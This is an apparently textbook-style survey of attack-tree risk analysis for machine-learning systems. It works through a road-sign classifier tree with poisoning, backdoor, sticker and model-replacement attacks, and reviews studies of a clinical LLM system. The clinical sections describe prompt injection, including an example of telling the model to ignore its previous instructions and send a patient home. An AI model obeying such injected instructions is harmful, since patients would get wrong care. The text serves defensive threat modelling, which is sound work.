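The validation of FRAME covered six real systems, including a malware classifier for e-mail and a model that ranks product reviews. Developers and researchers who worked closely with each system were shown its top-ranked attacks and asked whether these were the most significant risks. The system owners agreed with the rankings. Three experts on attacks against machine learning also discussed the results and gave joint ratings, which averaged 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

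This is weak evidence of accuracy, because everyone saw FRAME's answers before giving their own. People who read a plausible ranking may accept it even if they would have produced a different one. In a stronger test, the experts would rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's ranking, and then the two rankings would be compared. The experts did find one gap in the questionnaire. It has no question about the number of queries an attack needs, although a monitoring system is more likely to detect an attacker who sends many.

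### Attackers choose

A more basic objection to using probabilities is that machine parts fail by chance, whereas attackers decide what to do and may change their plans when they learn about a defence. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how this difference affects the division of a limited budget among sites that need protection. They found that the best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it so as to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. A defender who treats attacks as chance events could therefore protect the wrong sites.

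The objection applies to some numbers in the tree more than others. A probability for (g) makes sense because whether a printed pattern works on a model the attacker has never seen depends partly on luck. But the attacker chooses whether to print a pattern at all. The figure of 0.242 assumes that the attacker tries all four attacks, which few attackers would do given the costs.

| Attacks tried | Total cost | Probability that at least one works |
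|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 | 0.180 |
| The same, plus the backdoor | 29 | 0.222 |
| The same, plus data poisoning | 34 | 0.234 |
| The same, plus model replacement | 104 | 0.242 |

Each row counts a shared leaf only once. The backdoor costs 23 by itself but only 15 more for an attacker who is already putting up stickers. Data poisoning then adds just 5, because the attacker already has access to the training data. Model replacement triples the total cost and adds less than one percentage point. (The table assumes that the attacker pays for everything in advance. A more careful attacker would stop paying for an attack as soon as one of its steps failed.)

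One reply to the objection is therefore to use cost, which needs no assumption about how often people attack. If the costs are right, nobody with a budget below 14 can complete any attack in the tree. Another reply is to use the success probability of the attack most likely to succeed, 0.18, because a well-informed attacker with the resources for only one attempt would choose that attack.

Both results depend on who the attacker is. Suppose an employee who runs the update server can already publish an update, so that (e) has a probability of 1 and costs nothing. Model replacement then has a probability of 0.5 and costs 10, which makes it both the most likely and the cheapest attack. The company needs a separate set of values for each kind of attacker, because values averaged across an outsider and an employee would describe neither. Even with well-chosen values, the analyst can't predict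 the behavior of an attacker who cares more about avoiding arrest than about saving money, unless the analysis also includes the risk of being caught.

The analyst can also replace single values with ranges. If (g) is between 0.1 and 0.5 and (d) is between 0.4 and 0.8, adversarial examples have a probability between 0.04 and 0.40. The result reaches these extremes only if both leaves are at the same end of their ranges. To see which results are more typical, the analyst can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program picks a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, simulated financial losses in this way. For a ransomware attack on a machine learning system, they estimated an average loss of about $1.6 million a year, but much larger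 losses were possible, which the average alone doesn't show. The simulation shows how uncertain a result is, but it can't correct ranges that are wrong.

Comparing two attacks sometimes takes less information than the ranges suggest. Adversarial examples have a probability of g × d and the backdoor a × c × d, so (d) cancels out in a comparison. Adversarial examples are the more likely attack whenever g is greater than a × c, which is 0.1 with the invented values. An analyst who is confident that (g) is above 0.1 can rank the two attacks without deciding whether it is 0.2 or 0.4 or knowing how quickly road crews remove stickers.

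## Published attack trees for machine learning systems and what they found

*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) presents an early set of attack trees for machine learning, derived from security objectives such as protecting the integrity of the raw data. These trees give designers an overview of the threats and help them work out attack scenarios. Later studies also put values on the tree. Depending on the study, these values measure how often a model makes errors on attacked images, the risk at each node, or likelihood on a scale from 1 to 5.

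### Building a tree from a list of methods

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) covers attacks that combine machine learning steps with conventional ones. Researchers can measure how often a method of making adversarial examples fools a particular model, but for a step like breaking into a server they have to rely on sources such as crime reports. The paper therefore uses separate nodes for these methods and for conventional attack steps.

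To build a tree, the analyst first lists published methods in a matrix, with a row for each method and a column for each of four attributes:

- whether the altered input is digital or physical
- whether the attacker computes a separate change for each input
- whether the computation takes one step or many
- how much the attacker has to know about the model

The one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a digital attack that requires full knowledge of the model. RP2, the 2017 method for designing stop-sign stickers, also requires full knowledge of the model, but it is a physical attack and takes many steps.

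The analyst then writes attack scenarios until every method in the matrix appears in at least one. Each scenario lists the conventional steps and the methods that suit them. A slow method works for stickers because the attacker prepares them in advance, but an attacker who alters images between the camera and the classifier needs a method that keeps up with the video.

Finally, the analyst turns each scenario into a branch, with its attributes as the upper nodes. The sticker scenario looks like this:

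- Make the classifier misread a stop sign
  - Physical
    - Separate change for each input
      - Many steps
        - White-box
          - Sticker attack (AND)
            - Methods (OR)
              - RP2
            - Conventional steps (AND)
              - Get information about the model
              - Put the stickers on the sign

Scenarios with the same attributes share their upper nodes, so the branches merge into one tree. Yamaguchi and Aoki wrote seven scenarios for road signs, starting from four methods. Their tree has 68 nodes, including 9 leaves for methods and 23 for conventional steps.

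The procedure helps analysts who know security but not machine learning, since they can spot missing attacks by looking for methods without a scenario. But it finds only attacks that use a method from the matrix. It would miss leaf (r) in the road-sign tree, covering a stop sign with a printed speed-limit sign, because that attack requires no such method.

### Their formulas

For each node, Yamaguchi and Aoki calculate the attack probability and the smallest number of queries an attacker needs.

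| Node | Attack probability | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Error rate × ease of use | Queries the method needs |
| List of methods | Highest child | Lowest child |
| Conventional step | Assigned probability | Queries the step needs |
| List of conventional steps | Product | Sum |
| Scenario | Product of its two lists | Sum of its two lists |
| Attribute or root | Weighted sum of children | Lowest child |

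The error rate is the share of test images that the model misclassifies under attack. Ease of use is 0.9 for methods in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library, and 0.7 for methods that an attacker would have to program or adapt.

Suppose RP2 fools the road-sign classifier on 80% of images. Its code isn't in the library, so its value is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If getting information about the model has a probability of 0.01 and putting up the stickers 0.1, the conventional steps together have a probability of 0.001. The scenario's probability is then 0.56 × 0.001 = 0.00056. (The error rate and the probabilities of the two steps are invented.)

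The upper nodes use a weighted sum instead of the usual rules for an OR node, which give the probability of the most likely attack or the probability that at least one attack works. The weights represent how often attackers use each route, so the root gives the average success rate across a population of attackers. Query access is a leaf shared by many scenarios, but this causes no error because averaging never combines two scenarios as if they were independent events.

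The query calculation leaves out white-box attacks, which need no queries. In one of the systems studied, an attacker who trained a surrogate on public data needed 50 queries to learn which classes the target model could output. SimBA, a method that finds adversarial examples by querying the target, was allowed up to 100 queries, so the minimum for this system was 50.

### Three image systems

Yamaguchi and Aoki trained one classifier for German road signs, one for pneumonia in chest X-rays and one for items of clothing. They attacked the classifiers with 13 methods, 11 from the library and two they programmed themselves, and measured error rates on 50 test images. They assigned each conventional step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. Where a tree included all three kinds of access, they gave white-box attacks a weight of 0.1, surrogate attacks 0.3 and query attacks 0.6.

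The root probability was 1.05 in 1,000 for the clothing classifier, 0.054 in 1,000 for road signs and 0.0086 in 1,000 for pneumonia. The clothing classifier looks about 20 times as vulnerable as the road-sign classifier, but the difference may have little to do with the models. However easy a model is to fool, two conventional steps with a probability of 0.1 each limit a scenario to 0.01, and a third limits it to 0.001. If an analyst split "put the stickers on the sign", a step with a probability of 0.1, into buying vinyl and climbing a ladder, and gave each a probability of 0.1, the same attack would look ten times less likely.

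The minimum for road signs was 215 queries. A company could use such a figure to set a query limit for an online service where customers have accounts. The figure would be of little use against someone who owns an on-board computer, which would answer 215 queries in under half a minute if it classified ten pictures a second.

### A defence that raised the figure

Yamaguchi and Aoki then tested four defences on the clothing classifier, singly and in pairs.

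| Defence | Attack probability, in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 |
| Less data for training a surrogate | 1.04 |
| Harder query access | 0.538 |
| Query limit | 0.028 |
| Adversarial training and harder query access | 0.795 |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 0.013 |

Adversarial training raised the root probability by half, even though it should make a model harder to fool. The query limit helps explain this increase. Every query method needed more than the 50 queries allowed, so the limit ruled them all out, and the remaining probability came from surrogate and white-box attacks. Subtracting this remainder from the total gives the share due to query attacks.

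| | Query attacks | Surrogate and white-box attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.022 | 0.028 | 1.05 |
| Adversarial training | 1.567 | 0.013 | 1.58 |

Adversarial training halved the probability of surrogate and white-box attacks, but these had contributed less than 3% of the total. One of the query methods fooled the new model more often than the old one. A list of methods takes the value of its most successful method, so this raised the value of the whole list, and improvements against weaker methods on the list had no effect on it.

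The increase was probably not due to sampling error, even with only 50 images. SimBA had a value of 0.56, which means it fooled the original classifier on about 31 of them. If SimBA was also the method that improved, it must have fooled the new classifier on 47 or 48. Some of the extra errors may be ordinary mistakes, since adversarial training usually makes models less accurate on clean pictures. One method's success against one small classifier is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, and Bunzel's much larger comparison is evidence for it.

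Whether adversarial training looks harmful also depends on the assigned values. Its benefit and harm would balance if surrogate and white-box attacks counted about 37 times as much as they do now, relative to query attacks. A change that large is plausible, because two conventional steps that can each vary tenfold can change a scenario's value a hundredfold. For a company whose weights are easy to copy from a vehicle, adversarial training could look beneficial on the same measurements.

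Adversarial training raises the probability by half when there is no query limit, but adding it to a query limit cuts the probability by about half, from 0.028 to 0.013 in 1,000, because the limit stops the attack method that benefited from the training. Yamaguchi and Aoki recommend using both defences, which together reduce the probability to about an eightieth of its original value.

### Testing the query limit

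The calculation assumes that the query limit works perfectly. Yamaguchi and Aoki set the value of any method that needs more than 50 queries to zero because the system would block the attacker's account. But an attacker with two accounts could make 100 queries, which was enough for SimBA. If attackers had even a 10% chance of getting around the limit, query attacks would contribute 0.102 in 1,000, and the total would be 0.13 instead of 0.028.

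The fixed weights also overstate the benefit of the query limit. In parts of the tree with all three kinds of access, they assume that 60% of attackers keep trying queries after the limit has made them useless, whereas real attackers could switch to a surrogate. If the blocked attackers split between the other routes in the same proportions as everyone else, the total probability would be roughly 0.07 in 1,000 (0.028 ÷ 0.4). The limit would still be a strong defence, but it would reduce the probability to a fifteenth of its original value rather than to less than a thirtieth.

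The result for harder query access comes almost entirely from an assumption. Yamaguchi and Aoki halved the probability of the query access step, and the root probability fell by about half. This shows that most of the total depends on query access, but not that any real measure would make access twice as hard.

Using an error rate as the probability that an attack succeeds causes a further problem. The two are the same for an attacker who wants one picture misclassified and has one attempt. An attacker who can try many pictures will almost certainly succeed with one of them, even at a low error rate. Under the road-sign root's threshold of one half, with a sticker on every sign and one picture per passing, a method with an error rate of 45% fails and one with 55% succeeds, yet the formula gives them nearly the same value.

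Testing on more images would remove only a small part of the uncertainty. With 31 errors on 50 images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 74%, but the conventional steps are much more uncertain than that.

### Risk values for four security properties

*Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) covers misclassification along with other violations of a machine learning system's confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. It combines attack trees with a risk analysis. The analyst describes the system's architecture, identifies its assets in different operating environments, and evaluates the risk at each node to determine the overall risk of an attack. A review of academic papers supports the paper's account of the threats and their causes.

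An attack's place in a tree can change when the tree starts from a security property. Copying a model through queries violates confidentiality, so it can be a tree's main goal, but in the road-sign tree it is only a way to prepare adversarial examples. A company that draws a tree for each property may therefore need the same steps in more than one tree, and should check that their values are consistent.

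Attaching a risk to each node also requires care, because risk normally combines the probability of an event with the harm it causes. Write access to the training data, for example, does no harm until the attacker uses it. Suppose an attack needs two steps, each with a probability of 0.5, and causes 10 units of harm. The risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. An analyst who gave each step a risk of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and multiplied the two would get 25, because this counts the harm twice. It is safer to calculate the probability up to the root and then multiply by the harm once.

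### A clinical language-model system

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack trees to a model design for a healthcare system. Users type questions into a web application. A program called the orchestrator plans the necessary tasks, gathers patient records and outside information, and sends prompts to a large language model.

In earlier work, Nagaraja and Bahsi used STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat, to list the threats to each component. Such a list doesn't show how an attacker could get from a weakness in one component to harming a patient, so they then organised the threats into trees for three goals: intervening in medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to the system. Their detailed results cover the tree for medical procedures, which has five branches.

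| Branch | What the attacker does | Likelihood (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Adds instructions to the text the model reads | 4 |
| Session mismanagement | Takes over a session or alters what the system remembers from it | 3–4 |
| Orchestration errors | Adds, reorders or misdirects the orchestrator's tasks | 2–3 |
| Model tampering | Poisons, replaces or copies the model | 2–3 |
| Interception of the web session | Changes messages between the user and the web application | 3 |

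The likelihood score depends on how much technical skill and knowledge of clinical procedures an attack requires. Prompt injection gets a 4 because it requires little of either. An attacker who knows no medicine could tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend that a patient go home. Model tampering gets a 2 if the attacker has to break into the infrastructure, and a 3 if the attacker is an engineer already allowed to fine-tune the model.

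Within model tampering, poisoning is an AND node with three conditions. The attacker must have access to the training data or the training process, the hospital must be retraining or fine-tuning the model, and its data filtering must be weak. These conditions closely match leaves (a), (h) and (b) in the road-sign tree. Nagaraja and Bahsi's earlier threat model assumed that nobody trained the model further, which ruled out this kind of poisoning. They dropped the assumption because healthcare organisations adapt their models.

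### How misdiagnosis scored 20

Nagaraja and Bahsi identify four risks in this tree and multiply the likelihood of each by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

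For each risk, they take the likelihood from the most feasible path. An attacker can cause a misdiagnosis through any of the five branches, but prompt injection is the easiest, so misdiagnosis gets prompt injection's likelihood of 4. Prompt injection is usually not enough to cause an unauthorised procedure, because the orchestrator also has to carry out the model's instruction without a proper check. They therefore reduce the likelihood of that risk to 3.

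Under this rule, the score of 20 does not measure the risk of poisoning, and misdiagnosis would still score 20 if the hospital made model tampering impossible. If the hospital stopped prompt injection completely, the score would fall only to 15, because an outsider could still intercept a web session or steal a session token, each with a likelihood of 3. For an insider who understands how the sessions work, the likelihood would remain 4 and the score would stay at 20. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that other paths would become the main concern if a hospital hardened its prompt interface.

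The score of 4 for prompt injection may be too high for an attacker who wants to harm someone else. Anyone with an account can type a malicious instruction, but in the simplest case it affects only that person's session. To affect another patient's diagnosis, the attacker would have to take over an account or device, intercept messages, or hide the instruction in outside material that the system reads. The tree includes these routes, which take more effort than typing a prompt.

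The scale also treats insiders inconsistently. By its definitions, an attack that requires insider access should score 1 ("rare"). Yet insider access raises the likelihood of model tampering from 2 to 3 and of session mismanagement from 3 to 4. The definitions seem to be based on how rarely insiders attack, and the scores on how easily they would succeed. Scoring outsiders and insiders separately, as the road-sign tree does, would avoid this.

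The scores are Nagaraja and Bahsi's own judgements. When they published the study, they were still planning to ask healthcare professionals and security practitioners to check the method and its results. The ranking is a reasonable starting point for discussion at a hospital, but not evidence of how often such attacks would succeed there. They develop the approach in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which adds defences and scores from a standard system for rating software flaws.

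### Leaves and probabilities compared

A leaf in Yamaguchi and Aoki's trees is either a conventional step or a published method, so their trees grow whenever someone invents a new method. Nagaraja and Bahsi define leaves as single attack steps or actions in the system, and give all wordings of a malicious prompt one likelihood score. This keeps the tree small, but an analyst can't use it to see whether a defence stops only some prompts. Hoseini and colleagues evaluate risk at every node, not only at the leaves.

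Only Yamaguchi and Aoki calculate a probability in the ordinary sense, and even theirs mixes error rates, which describe what happens when someone attacks, with weights, which describe which attacks people choose. They suggest crime reports as a source for conventional steps, but those reports seldom count failed attempts. Nagaraja and Bahsi's likelihoods are ratings, and Hoseini and colleagues use "risk" for a measure that is neither a probability nor a likelihood rating.

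Published trees rate attacks in different ways, which matters to a company that wants to reuse one. Suppose the sticker pattern in leaf (g) of the road-sign tree, which is made on a surrogate model, fools the classifier on 60% of pictures in tests. If the method comes from the public library, Yamaguchi and Aoki's formula gives the attack a value of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Nagaraja and Bahsi's scale might give it a 3, for "feasible with moderate effort". In the road-sign tree, the pattern fails if the required success rate is assumed to be 80%. The company can copy the branches of a published tree, but it has to work out the values again for its own root goal.

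## Choosing and placing defences

Once a company has values for its own tree, it can compare defences before paying for any of them. The analyst adds each possible defence to the tree, changes the values of the leaves it affects and recalculates the root.

### Adding defences to the tree

A plain attack tree contains only the attacker's actions, so it can't show how an attacker might get around a defence. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) therefore adds nodes for the defender. In an attack-defence tree, any node, including the root, can have a countermeasure. The countermeasure can have sub-goals joined by AND or OR, and the attacker can counter it in turn.

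In one example, a data centre employs a security guard because burglars can force its locks. The guard carries keys to every room, so burglars can now bribe or overpower the guard, or steal the keys. The data centre then installs cameras to prevent these attacks. An attack tree drawn before the data centre hired the guard would contain none of them.

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, give a rule for the probability that an attack works despite a countermeasure, if the two are independent:

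probability with the defence = P(attack) × (1 − P(defence))

In one example, an attacker can reach a server as an insider, as an outsider or by stealing the machine. The outsider's attack works with probability 0.4. A firewall that stops it with probability 0.4 reduces this to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But the probability that at least one of the three attacks works falls only from 0.70 to 0.62, because the firewall doesn't affect insiders or thieves.

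The road-sign tree with its original seven leaves could have these defences:

- For a week, the classifier reads at least half of the stop signs the fleet passes as speed-limit signs (OR)
  - *Defence:* Notice the errors and end them within the week (AND)
    - Compare the vehicles' logs with the map of stop signs
    - Restore the previous model and clean the signs
  - Training-phase branch: change the model (OR)
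    - Data poisoning (AND)
      - (a)* Get write access to the training data
        - *Defence:* Accept only pictures with a signed record of their source
          - *Counter-attack:* Take over a trusted contributor's account
      - (b) Mislabelled images pass the checks and shift the model's decision
    - Backdoor (SAND)
      - Plant the backdoor (AND)
        - (a)* Get write access to the training data
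        - (c) Images with the trigger pass the checks and implant a backdoor
      - (d)* Put stickers on enough signs
        - *Defence:* Remove strange stickers quickly
    - Model replacement (SAND)
      - (e) Gain the ability to publish an update
        - *Defence:* Require two people to approve every update
      - (f) The swapped model passes the release test
  - Inference-phase branch: change the input (OR)
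    - Adversarial examples (SAND)
      - (g) A sticker pattern made on a surrogate model fools the classifier
        - *Defence:* Adversarial training
      - (d)* Put stickers on enough signs

Suppose the source records stop 75% of the attackers who would otherwise get write access, so (a) falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If attackers have a 20% chance of taking over a trusted account, the records stop only 60% of these attackers (0.75 × 0.8), and (a) is 0.08.

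A defence on a shared leaf applies wherever that leaf appears, so the choice of leaf matters. Adversarial training belongs at (g), not (d), because it would probably do little against a backdoor's trigger. Cutting the probability of (d) by two-thirds lowers the root probability from 0.242 to 0.100, while the same cut to (g) lowers it only to 0.136, because the backdoor is as likely to work as before.

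### Preventing, detecting and limiting harm

Some defences make a leaf harder to achieve, while others help the company notice an attack or reduce the damage. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* describes Roy and colleagues' attack-countermeasure trees, which have separate nodes for attacks, detection and mitigation. Wang and Liu later added nodes for deception.

In the road-sign tree, detection can prevent the attacker from reaching the root goal because the errors have to last a week. If the company has a 90% chance of noticing them in time and, having noticed, an 80% chance of ending them in time, the defence works with a probability of 0.72 and the root probability falls to 0.242 × 0.28 = 0.068. None of the three preventive defences compared below lowers it as much alone. A countermeasure at the root also covers attacks that are missing from the tree.

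This figure assumes that the company can respond equally well to every attack. Restoring the previous model undoes data poisoning, a backdoor or a file swap, but it doesn't stop adversarial examples, which require road crews to clean the signs. Detection also leaves people in danger until the company responds. If the root goal were a single misread stop sign, detection would come too late to prevent it.

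The company could also limit the harm by making vehicles slow down at every stop sign on the map, whatever the classifier's output. The classifier would still misread the signs, so the root probability would stay at 0.242, but fewer vehicles would crash. The analyst should therefore adjust the estimate of harm for this defence, not the leaf values.

### Leaves that cheap attacks have in common

The analyst lists the minimal attacks, crosses out those that the attacker lacks the resources to carry out, and looks for leaves that all the remaining attacks need.

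| Attacker's budget | Affordable attacks | Leaves they all need | Smallest sets of leaves to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | (g, d) | g and d | g alone or d alone |
| 20 | (g, d), (a, b) | None | One leaf from each attack |
| 30 | (g, d), (a, b), (a, c, d) | None | a and d, a and g, or b and d |

Against an attacker with a budget of 14, the company can block either (g) or (d), whichever is easier. An attacker with a budget of 20 or more always has an alternative unless the company blocks at least two leaves.

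*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) measures security by the greatest damage an attacker can do with a given budget. It proves that finding this figure is NP-complete in general, although a faster calculation from the leaves upwards works when no branches share a leaf. If only reaching the root counts as damage, the figure for the road-sign tree rises from zero to its maximum at a budget of 14.

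In the more detailed version of the tree, leaf (r), where the attacker covers stop signs with printed speed-limit signs, is a complete attack by itself, so defenders have to block it if the attacker can afford it. Road crews who check stop signs for anything unusual could block both (d) and (r).

### Why the measures disagree

The company is considering three defences: keeping source records, removing stickers and requiring two people to approve every update. The effects of these defences on the leaves are invented, as are the leaf values.

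| Defence | Change to the leaf | Probability that at least one attack works | Probability of the likeliest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.242 | 0.18 |
| Source records | (a) from 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.202 | 0.18 |
| Sticker removal | (d) from 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.06 |
| Approval of updates | (e) from 0.02 to 0.002 | 0.235 | 0.18 |

Approval of updates cuts the probability of model replacement by 90%, a larger reduction than either of the other defences makes to its leaves, but hardly changes the probability at the root. Model replacement had a probability of only 0.01, so even blocking it completely would achieve little. Source records cut the probabilities of data poisoning and the backdoor to a quarter, but adversarial examples, which don't need access to the training data, are still the most likely attack.

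The analyst can also ask how much each defence raises the attacker's cost. In a separate calculation, each defence adds 20 to the cost of its leaf.

| Leaf that costs 20 more | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Model replacement | Adversarial examples | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23 | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| (a) | 35 | 43 | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| (d) | 15 | 43 | 70 | 34 | 15 |
| (e) | 15 | 23 | 90 | 14 | 14 |
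| (a) and (d) | 35 | 63 | 70 | 34 | 34 |

Sticker removal more than halved the probability at the root, but it raises the cost of the cheapest attack only from 14 to 15, because the attacker switches to data poisoning. When a defence moves an attacker to another branch, the effect is called displacement.

The probability that at least one attack works tells a company its overall exposure. The probability of the most likely attack helps it decide which branch to work on next. The cost of the cheapest attack helps it judge which attackers can't afford any attack.

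The cost table makes displacement look worse than it is, because data poisoning has only a 0.02 probability of success. An attacker who can repeat an attack until it works spends, on average, its cost divided by its probability of success. For adversarial examples, this is 14 ÷ 0.18, or about 78. If sticker removal adds 20 to the cost of (d) and cuts its probability to 0.2, the figure rises to 34 ÷ 0.06, or about 567. Data poisoning would cost 750 per success, so this attacker would keep using stickers but pay about seven times as much. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker pays the full cost each time.

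The best defence also depends on the attacker. For an employee who can already publish updates, (e) is 1, and the probability that at least one attack works is 0.617 if the other values stay the same. Sticker removal lowers this to 0.546, and source records lower it to 0.597. The approval rule lowers it to 0.272 if it cuts (e) to 0.1, which makes it the best of the three against this employee, although it does very little against an outsider.

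*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models the choice of defences as a game. The defender sets the strength of each control, then the attacker picks the best response and can change route after a failed attempt. An attack that succeeds after time T is worth e^(−λT) to the attacker, where λ is larger for a less patient attacker, and a failed attack is worth nothing. If λ is 0.1 per day, a defence that delays success from day 5 to day 20 lowers the attack's value from 0.61 to 0.14. According to the paper, a defender who assumes that attackers follow a fixed rule of thumb can do very badly.

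Stronger controls in this game also inconvenience legitimate users, as do stronger road-sign defences. For example, a slow approval process for updates could delay the return to the previous model after an attack, which would weaken the countermeasure at the root.

### Choosing within a budget

*How well can I secure my system?* (Kordy and Wideł, 2017) uses an attack-defence tree to choose countermeasures within a defender's budget. The method pairs each attack with the smallest sets of defences that stop it, then uses integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to select the best affordable set. The analyst must define "best", such as leaving as few attacks as possible undefended or making the cheapest remaining attack as expensive as possible.

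In one example, Eve wants the password to Bob's computer. She can guess it, or steal a file of scrambled passwords and crack it with a program. Bob can encrypt his disk or choose a very strong password. The encryption fails if Eve watches Bob type the second password that unlocks the disk, but security training can teach him to prevent this. A very strong password stops every version of the cracking attack, so it seems like the better choice.

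The tree in the example has no countermeasure to guessing, although a very strong password would make guessing harder too. Kordy and Wideł assume that no action appears more than once, so they can't attach the same defence to both attacks. They also assume that every attempted action succeeds. *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power* applied their method, and others that allow repeated actions, to tampering with power meters, and introduced a tool that automates the analysis.

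Scoring each defence separately can also undervalue defences that work better together. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gathers the defences that appear on the most important attack paths, then selects the set with the highest total value within a budget. This is a knapsack problem, in which the value of a set is the sum of its members' values. In the road-sign cost table, a defence on (a) alone adds nothing to the cost of the cheapest attack and a defence on (d) alone adds 1, so the pair would be valued at 1, although together they add 20. With only a few defences, it is safer to recalculate the whole tree for every combination.

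*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) uses a Pareto front to compare the attacker's and defender's options. For the road-sign company, suppose that approving updates costs 2, keeping source records costs 4 and removing stickers costs 6. The table shows which of the eight possible combinations of these defences, including no defence, are on the Pareto front for price and security.

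| Measure of security | Combinations on the front |
|---|---|
| Probability that at least one attack works | All except source records with approval of updates |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | No defence; sticker removal |
| Cost of the cheapest attack | No defence; sticker removal; sticker removal with source records |

With a budget of 6, sticker removal is the best choice on all three measures, so the company can buy it without deciding which measure is right. With a budget of 4, source records lower the total probability, but no affordable defence improves either of the other two measures.

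### A study that uses standard vulnerability scores

In March 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi added defences to their trees for a healthcare system in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They scored the leaves with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. For each attack step, they looked for a similar flaw in public records and reused its rating. The exploitability E, which measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw, is:

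E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it describes | Weight in the easiest case | Weight in a harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV (attack vector) | How close the attacker must be | 0.85 (anywhere on the network) | 0.20 (physical contact) |
| AC (attack complexity) | Whether the attack needs special conditions | 0.77 (no) | 0.44 (yes) |
| PR (privileges required) | What kind of account the attacker needs | 0.85 (none) | 0.27 (administrator) |
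| UI (user interaction) | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | 0.85 (no) | 0.62 (yes) |

A step that is easy in every respect has an exploitability of 3.89. An OR node takes the highest value of its children, because the attacker chooses the easiest option, and an AND node takes the lowest. A SAND node also takes the lowest value, after the complexity of the final step is adjusted. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the impact once, at the root. The impact of interfering with medical procedures is 3.60, so the easiest attack scores 7.5 out of 10 after rounding.

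Four of the five branches for this goal score 7.5. Prompt injection and model tampering tie, although Nagaraja and Bahsi rated prompt injection as clearly more likely in their earlier study. They attribute such ties to CVSS's coarse scale and to their focus on attacks over a network, and advise readers to look at how much a defence changes a score. This is reasonable, but it means a hospital can't use the scores to decide which branch to tackle first.

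A defence changes one or more factors. For example, strong multi-factor login raises the privileges an attacker needs to take over a user's account, which lowers that step's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Alerts and logs leave the score unchanged because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed once. Under that rule, the road-sign company's log comparison would not change the score, although it does more against the root goal than any of the three preventive defences.

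For prompt injection, the attacker must first control the text that reaches the model, then insert a malicious instruction. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four defence scenarios.

| Scenario | Getting control | Injecting the instruction | Whole path | CVSS score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect the easiest way to get control | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
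| Protect all five ways | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Protect only against injection | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect both steps | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The cost levels run from 1, for a minor change of settings, to 4, for an organisation-wide programme. They combine engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. The table gives the range of levels among the defences in each scenario, not their total, so protecting all five ways looks no more expensive than protecting one, even though it includes the same defence and five others. A hospital would have to estimate the actual costs before using these results to choose.

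For attacks on the program that coordinates the system's tasks, protecting only the final step brings the path down to 1.62, as low as protecting everything. The same defence leaves the prompt injection path at 2.22, so the better place for a defence depends on the branch.

Each scenario describes a single path, so the scenarios don't account for attackers switching to another one. If the hospital reduces the exploitability of prompt injection to 1.62, three other branches remain at 3.89. Under the study's rule for OR nodes, the score for the whole goal stays at 7.5.

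The adjustment at SAND nodes can also exaggerate the effect of a defence. The final step takes on the complexity of most of the ways to reach it, and a tie counts as high complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this conservative, but high complexity lowers the score. If there are two easy ways in and the hospital protects one, the final step's score falls from 3.89 to 2.22, even though the step is still as easy as before for an attacker who uses the other way in.

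### Testing the minimum rule

An AND node takes the lowest value among its steps, so an extra required step changes the score only if it is harder than every existing step. Like the expert ratings of Jakšić and colleagues, this score doesn't reflect how many steps an attack has. If an attack has an exploitability of 2.22 and the hospital adds a login with a value of 2.84, the score is still 2.22, and it would be the same with ten such logins. But if each login independently stopped one attacker in ten, ten logins would stop about 65% of attackers.

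The last scenario in the table has the same problem. Requiring a person to approve important medical actions lowers the exploitability of the injection step from 2.22 to 1.62, but the whole path was already at 1.62, so its score doesn't change. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can help a hospital avoid paying for defences that don't reduce the path's exploitability. But the attacker is still less likely to succeed, because they now have to deceive a clinician as well.

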